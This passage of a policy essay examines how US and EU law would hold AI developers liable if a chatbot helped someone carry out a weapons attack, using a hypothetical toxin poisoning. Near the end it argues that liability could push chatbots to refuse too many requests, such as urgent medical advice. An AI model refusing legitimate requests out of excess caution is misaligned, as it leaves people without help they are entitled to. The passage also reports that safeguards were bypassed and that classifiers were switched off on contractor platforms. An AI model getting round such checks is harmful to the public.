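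A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Its section on weapons concerns whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people, which is close to the idea of uplift. Companies that sign must define in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

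These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now obtain access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Members of the public can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but they cannot claim compensation through a complaint.

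| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Test, assess and reduce risks, report incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
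| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state office | The Commission's AI Office |
| Can attack victims sue under it? | No | No | No |

### An honest report about a dangerous model

Suppose the developer in the toxin example had written an undemanding framework and followed it, published an accurate summary of its tests, admitted that the model could help someone make a toxin, and reported the attack on time. Neither American law would penalise it, even though its chatbot had helped to poison 200 people.

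If the company had instead promised a classifier that covered toxins and then left them out, California could fine it up to $1 million for that violation, or 0.25% of the hypothetical $400 million loss. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million for failing to reduce the risk. That fine would punish poor risk management rather than the injuries, and the victims would get none of it.

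Legislators have good reasons to regulate disclosure first. Safeguards change every few months, so a statute that required a particular classifier would soon be out of date. Requiring developers to publish also offsets a weakness in tort law. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is worrying because society relies on them to find those risks.

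But the American laws only require summaries of the assessments that the company's own framework calls for. A developer could avoid awkward results by promising fewer tests, and violations by keeping its promises vague. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. The EU's system is closer to this than either American statute.

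### Using a violation in a negligence case

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing rights and remedies intact, so the toxin victims could still sue for negligence. Californians are already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Analysis* notes. A violation of SB 53 could help prove that lack of care.

It might even create a presumption. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, California courts presume that a defendant was careless if:

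- it violated a statute;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the statute was there to prevent that kind of event; and
- the victim belongs to the group it was there to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

Many violations would fail the second condition. A late incident report cannot have caused the attack it should have described. A misleading safety statement probably didn't affect victims who never read it, though they might argue that an honest one would have led a regulator to act. The missing classifier is the most useful violation for the victims, because its absence could have let the attacker's requests through. On the last two conditions, the victims could quote the findings in which the legislature mentions biological attacks and says that safety depends partly on developers "taking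 due care".

The developer's best reply is that negligence per se normally relies on a standard that lawmakers chose, whereas the developer wrote this framework itself. In New York, it could add that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action and expressly lets developers argue that someone else was responsible. These are good arguments against automatically presuming negligence, but a jury could probably still hear about the violation and decide how much it mattered.

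The records these laws require may help victims in court more than violations of the laws do. A developer that blacks out parts of a published document must keep the full version for five years, so a court could order the developer to produce it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a court might still be able to order the developer to hand over its own copy. In the EU, under the new product liability rules, a breach of the AI Act might also support a presumption that the product was defective.

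### The liability rule California rejected

California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, the attorney general could have sued if a failure of care led to death or injury, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

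Opponents compared AI to a basic component. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that the maker of an electric motor can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, and shouldn't be liable if someone does. Meta argued that the company that trained a model should not always be held responsible, since many others may build on it. The Argument replies that consumer chatbots result from thousands of design decisions, and that most people use them through an app the developer controls. That reply works well for closed models, but Meta's point is stronger for open-weight models that someone else has retrained.

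Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The objection was reasonable, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. The important difference is that SB 53 contains no general duty of care. California's ordinary negligence law already imposed such a duty, so SB 1047 would mainly have added a public enforcer with a reason to act before an attack.

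The Argument also reports a poll in which 79% of American voters said companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. The poll is a poor guide to what voters think about weapons because its question covers both users who trusted bad advice and criminals who used accurate advice to hurt other people.

### A federal right to sue

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue. The act would settle in every state the question that *Garcia* left open. The toxin victims would still have to prove a defect and show that the attacker's crime had not broken the chain of causation.

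The Trump America AI Act, a broader federal proposal, contains similar claims. Mondaq's *The Trump America AI Act* warns that smaller developers may lack the money to defend themselves against several enforcers at once. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a federal bill that would also require developers to mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms and make them share liability with the companies that deploy their models. Those provisions would fit the case of the chemistry tutoring app.

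The cost to small companies is a fair concern, though they can already be sued under the rules of fifty states. A single federal claim would be simpler only if it replaced some of those rules, which could leave victims in some states worse off.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Other bills would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would make developers immune from civil suits over mistakes that happen when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would need to have published specified information about the model and not have been reckless. The Act would not protect the developer in the toxin case, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client.

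An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as a weapons attack that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people. The protection would apply if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

The argument for such protection is that companies would know in advance what the law expects of them. It would also ease the problem Ramakrishnan describes, since a developer could publish bad news about its model without exposing itself to negligence claims. But SB 3444 asks for too little in return. A company could publish a report, carelessly leave a known gap in its classifier, and owe nothing. The threshold is also perverse, because victims could sue for negligence if an attack seriously injured 99 people but not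 if it injured 100. The protection would be easier to defend if an independent body first had to confirm that the safeguards worked.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so the AI LEAD and RISE Acts would need new lead sponsors. Illinois lawmakers did pass a different bill, SB 315, on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

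### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would override some state AI rules.

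An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has consistently argued that the administration lacks the power to override state law this way. Lawsuits may still put pressure on a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department.

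Supporters of a national standard say companies can't be expected to follow fifty conflicting laws, though frontier safety laws conflict fairly little so far because New York rewrote its law to match California's. A stronger argument is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and the federal government has the classified knowledge to assess them.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their first draft included a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The narrower version they introduced in July would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group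 Encode AI called it "meaningfully better", in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The bill would also go further than SB 53 in an emergency. A federal official could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Wilful violations would be crimes. The independent auditors would get broad immunity from suits over harms they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct (PolicyRisk, *HR9925*, 2026). That might attract more auditors, but victims could not sue an auditor for mere carelessness.

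For the toxin victims, the most important provision preserves generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. A state duty of care written only for AI developers, like the one in SB 1047, is less certain to survive because it would not be general law, though it would not clearly fall within the three restricted areas either.

Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections, which improves the prospects for stronger state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, whereas a federal ceiling would bar such stricter state rules. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when one requires faster reports and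 the other requires better audits.

The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July and will lapse with the other bills in January unless Congress acts first. A new version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and his administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. The RAISE Act will take effect two days before the new Congress takes office unless a court blocks it.

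## What could a developer lose, and would liability reduce misuse?

A developer could lose a lot of money over a weapons attack even if no court held it liable. It might face legal bills and official inquiries, and lose insurance cover, customers and staff. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe such risks to investors. Anthropic did so in a filing of 26 October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO).

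### What Anthropic told investors

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The discussion of risks is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help malicious people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them.

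A long list of risks is weak evidence that any of them is likely. Lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of because shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss the company warned them about. The sentence about weapons deserves more weight because it describes what existing models can do, and a company can be sued for misleading investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, argues that the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

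The warnings did not visibly deter investors. Three weeks later, Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range, at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). Investors may still have taken the risk of misuse into account, since nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

### Legal bills and official inquiries

No developer appears to have paid damages or a settlement over a chatbot's help with a weapon of mass harm, so the known costs come from other disputes. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links a reserve of more than $500 million for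 litigation losses to sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of SpaceX's subsidiary xAI. These sums are a poor guide to the cost of a poisoning or an epidemic.

Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A developer that had made such a promise to the maker of the chemistry tutoring app might have to pay the app maker's damages as well as its own.

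Officials can burden a developer by investigating it, even if they never win a case. Sellers reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic an investigative demand. Officials in Florida and Canada have questioned OpenAI about the university and school shootings. SpaceX told investors that regulators' inquiries into xAI could make it lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. None of the companies seems to have published how much staff time or business it has lost because of these inquiries.

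### Insurers are writing AI out of their policies

General liability insurance pays when a business injures an outsider. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered harm from a chatbot. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now trying to settle this, more often by excluding AI than by covering it.

In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" (Jones Day, 2026). The exclusion applies to any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), which includes practically every chatbot. The insurer Berkley has also introduced an exclusion, which it calls "absolute".

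Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. That figure doesn't show what share of businesses have lost cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) raises the possibility that some insurers would rather charge more for the risk than exclude it.

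The standard exclusion probably matters more to the tutoring app's maker than to a frontier developer, which can negotiate its own policy. But even a frontier developer may not find enough cover. Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there has been no publicly known attack of this kind. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from many customers at once.

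### Is the damage to reputation real?

Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt the industry's reputation. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it. The press investigations of 2026 embarrassed several companies, but no published figures show how many customers left because of them. Losing even one large customer could matter to Anthropic, which gets much of its revenue from a small number of them.

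In the clearest case of a developer losing a customer, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In its IPO filing, Anthropic says the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and make other customers hesitate (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). It also warns that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could weaken its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Commercial pressure can therefore discourage caution as well as encourage it.

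There is even less evidence about how weapons misuse would affect staffing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". The warning was about AI's dangers in general, and one resignation is weak evidence of whether weapons misuse would make hiring harder.

### When the harm is larger than the company

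Damages can't deter a company from causing losses far beyond what it could pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $1 trillion and the developer can pay at most $100 billion:

share of the harm that damages can reflect = $100 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 10%

Now suppose that a better safeguard would cost $400 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points:

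saving to everyone: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

saving to the developer: 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The safeguard's benefit to society well exceeds its cost, but a developer that cared only about damages would leave it out. If the victims had only a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected saving would fall to $50 million.

The hypothetical $100 billion is not far from what a leading developer has. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion before its IPO. Anthropic (2026) said it was selling 956 million shares, which at $83 each would raise another $79 billion before fees. But Mowshowitz also estimates that it has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, so victims might have to compete with other creditors.

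Shareholders would lose much more than the damages if an attack destroyed confidence in the company. The lost market value would not go to victims, but the fear of losing it could make managers careful. That fear should be strongest at a company worth $1.5 trillion. A small company that publishes an open-weight model has far less to lose, though its model might be just as useful to an attacker.

### Proposals for closing the gap

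Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for advanced AI and proposes requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer would charge for the risk every year, before any attack. If a developer had to carry $50 billion of cover and the yearly chance of a full claim was 0.1%, the annual premium would have to be at least $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk could save the developer $25 million a year, provided the insurer could tell that it worked.

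That condition is hard to meet because even the developers are unsure how well their tests predict real attacks. The cover would also pay only a twentieth of a $1 trillion loss. Compulsory insurance would be more useful for attacks like the one in the toxin example, whose hypothetical cost of $400 million is well within what insurers can pay.

Weil's other proposal is to award punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses, after smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose a careless failure in a classifier contributes to an attack that costs $5 million, and that one failure in a thousand like it would instead cost $1 trillion. The developer has imposed an expected loss of $1 billion, but could pay only a tenth of the catastrophe. A court would add the part that it could never collect afterwards:

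punitive damages = 1/1,000 × ($1 trillion − $100 billion) = $900 million

The developer would then pay for the danger while it still had the money. But someone would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure, and experts could defend very different figures. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation would be constitutional, and this award would be 180 times that compensation. If police caught the attacker before anyone was hurt, probably nobody would have an injury to sue over.

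A state-backed scheme could copy the one for American nuclear power, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant's operator carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for anything beyond it.

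A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. It would also make compensation more certain. But a cap weakens deterrence, because everyone else bears the losses above it. Nuclear operators also need a licence and accept regular inspections, so the scheme doesn't rely on the fear of damages to keep reactors safe. Capping AI developers' liability without similar inspections would be bad for the public.

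### The case for liability

The developer of a closed model knows more about it than anyone outside the company and can change its safeguards within days. Making the developer pay for careless failures puts the cost on the company best able to prevent them. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts judge each failure after it has happened, so nobody has to write the right rule in advance. They also think companies will find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one regulator.

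A general duty to take reasonable care could cover risks that a regulator might well not have thought to write a rule about, such as the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's classifiers were off. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned the classifiers off also turned off the records of what they flagged. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers and used the unprotected models.

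Van der Merwe and colleagues note, however, that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most claims settle before judges can clarify the law. Developers would learn little about the safeguards they need in 2030 from a ruling that year on a 2026 classifier. The prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit may still influence them before any ruling.

### Would developers stop looking for danger?

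The most serious objection may be Ramakrishnan's, that liability could make developers reluctant to look for new risks and disclose them. A test that finds a danger helps victims prove that the developer knew about it. A developer that never runs the test avoids creating this evidence and saves the cost of testing.

The same contractor case shows how liability could discourage developers from looking for misuse and publishing what they find. Anthropic searched the affected conversations and found 1,197 that looked high-risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then published the results. Had an attack followed, the report would have given the victims strong evidence, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits might never have ordered the search.

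One reply is that courts can also penalize a developer for failing to test, since a jury has good reason to find a developer careless if it skips tests its competitors run. This works for established tests, but Ramakrishnan worries most about new, poorly understood risks that have no standard test. Strict liability would help a little, because victims would not need to prove what the developer knew, but test results could still help them prove causation.

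Anthropic's willingness to publish suggests that fear of lawsuits isn't overwhelming. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so it gains more from openness than most of its competitors would. Nobody appears to have measured how much liability discourages developers from testing their models or disclosing what they find. Safe-harbour bills are meant to remove the fear of disclosure, but they also weaken the incentive to take care.

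### Refusals and open-weight models

Liability may also make chatbots refuse too many requests. If a chatbot helps someone develop a medicine, the developer of the chatbot receives only a small part of the benefit, but if it helps someone poison people, the developer could owe damages for all of the harm. The Argument, which supports liability, makes a similar point about medical advice. Chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to an emergency room, and developers might prevent chatbots from doing this if any medical advice made the developers liable.

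Competition limits this effect because customers can switch to a more helpful chatbot. Courts can also limit it if they count the useful answers that a safeguard blocks as a drawback of that safeguard.

Neither damages nor insurance requirements would do much about someone who anonymously posts an altered open-weight model. Victims might not be able to identify that person or collect any money. If liability made closed models stricter, some attackers would switch to open ones, where nobody reviews their requests. Still, a lawsuit can reach the company that first published the model if it has assets in a country whose courts will hear the case. The threat of a lawsuit might persuade that company to filter hazardous material out of the training data before release.

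### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release certain models. The regulator could refuse without waiting for an attack or proving who caused it, and its power would not depend on how much the developer could pay. It could also require tests that the developer would rather avoid, which addresses part of Ramakrishnan's objection.

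Licensing has familiar weaknesses. Regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee, their rules can fall behind the technology, and the companies may gain too much influence over them. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they recommend keeping tort law alongside it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed compulsory testing for catastrophic risks and said that compliance should not by itself give a developer immunity from state-law claims. If Congress adopted both proposals, a developer that passed the tests but carelessly left its classifier switched off could still be sued.

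Prior review would be most valuable for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them after release. It would not stop a developer in another country from publishing one.
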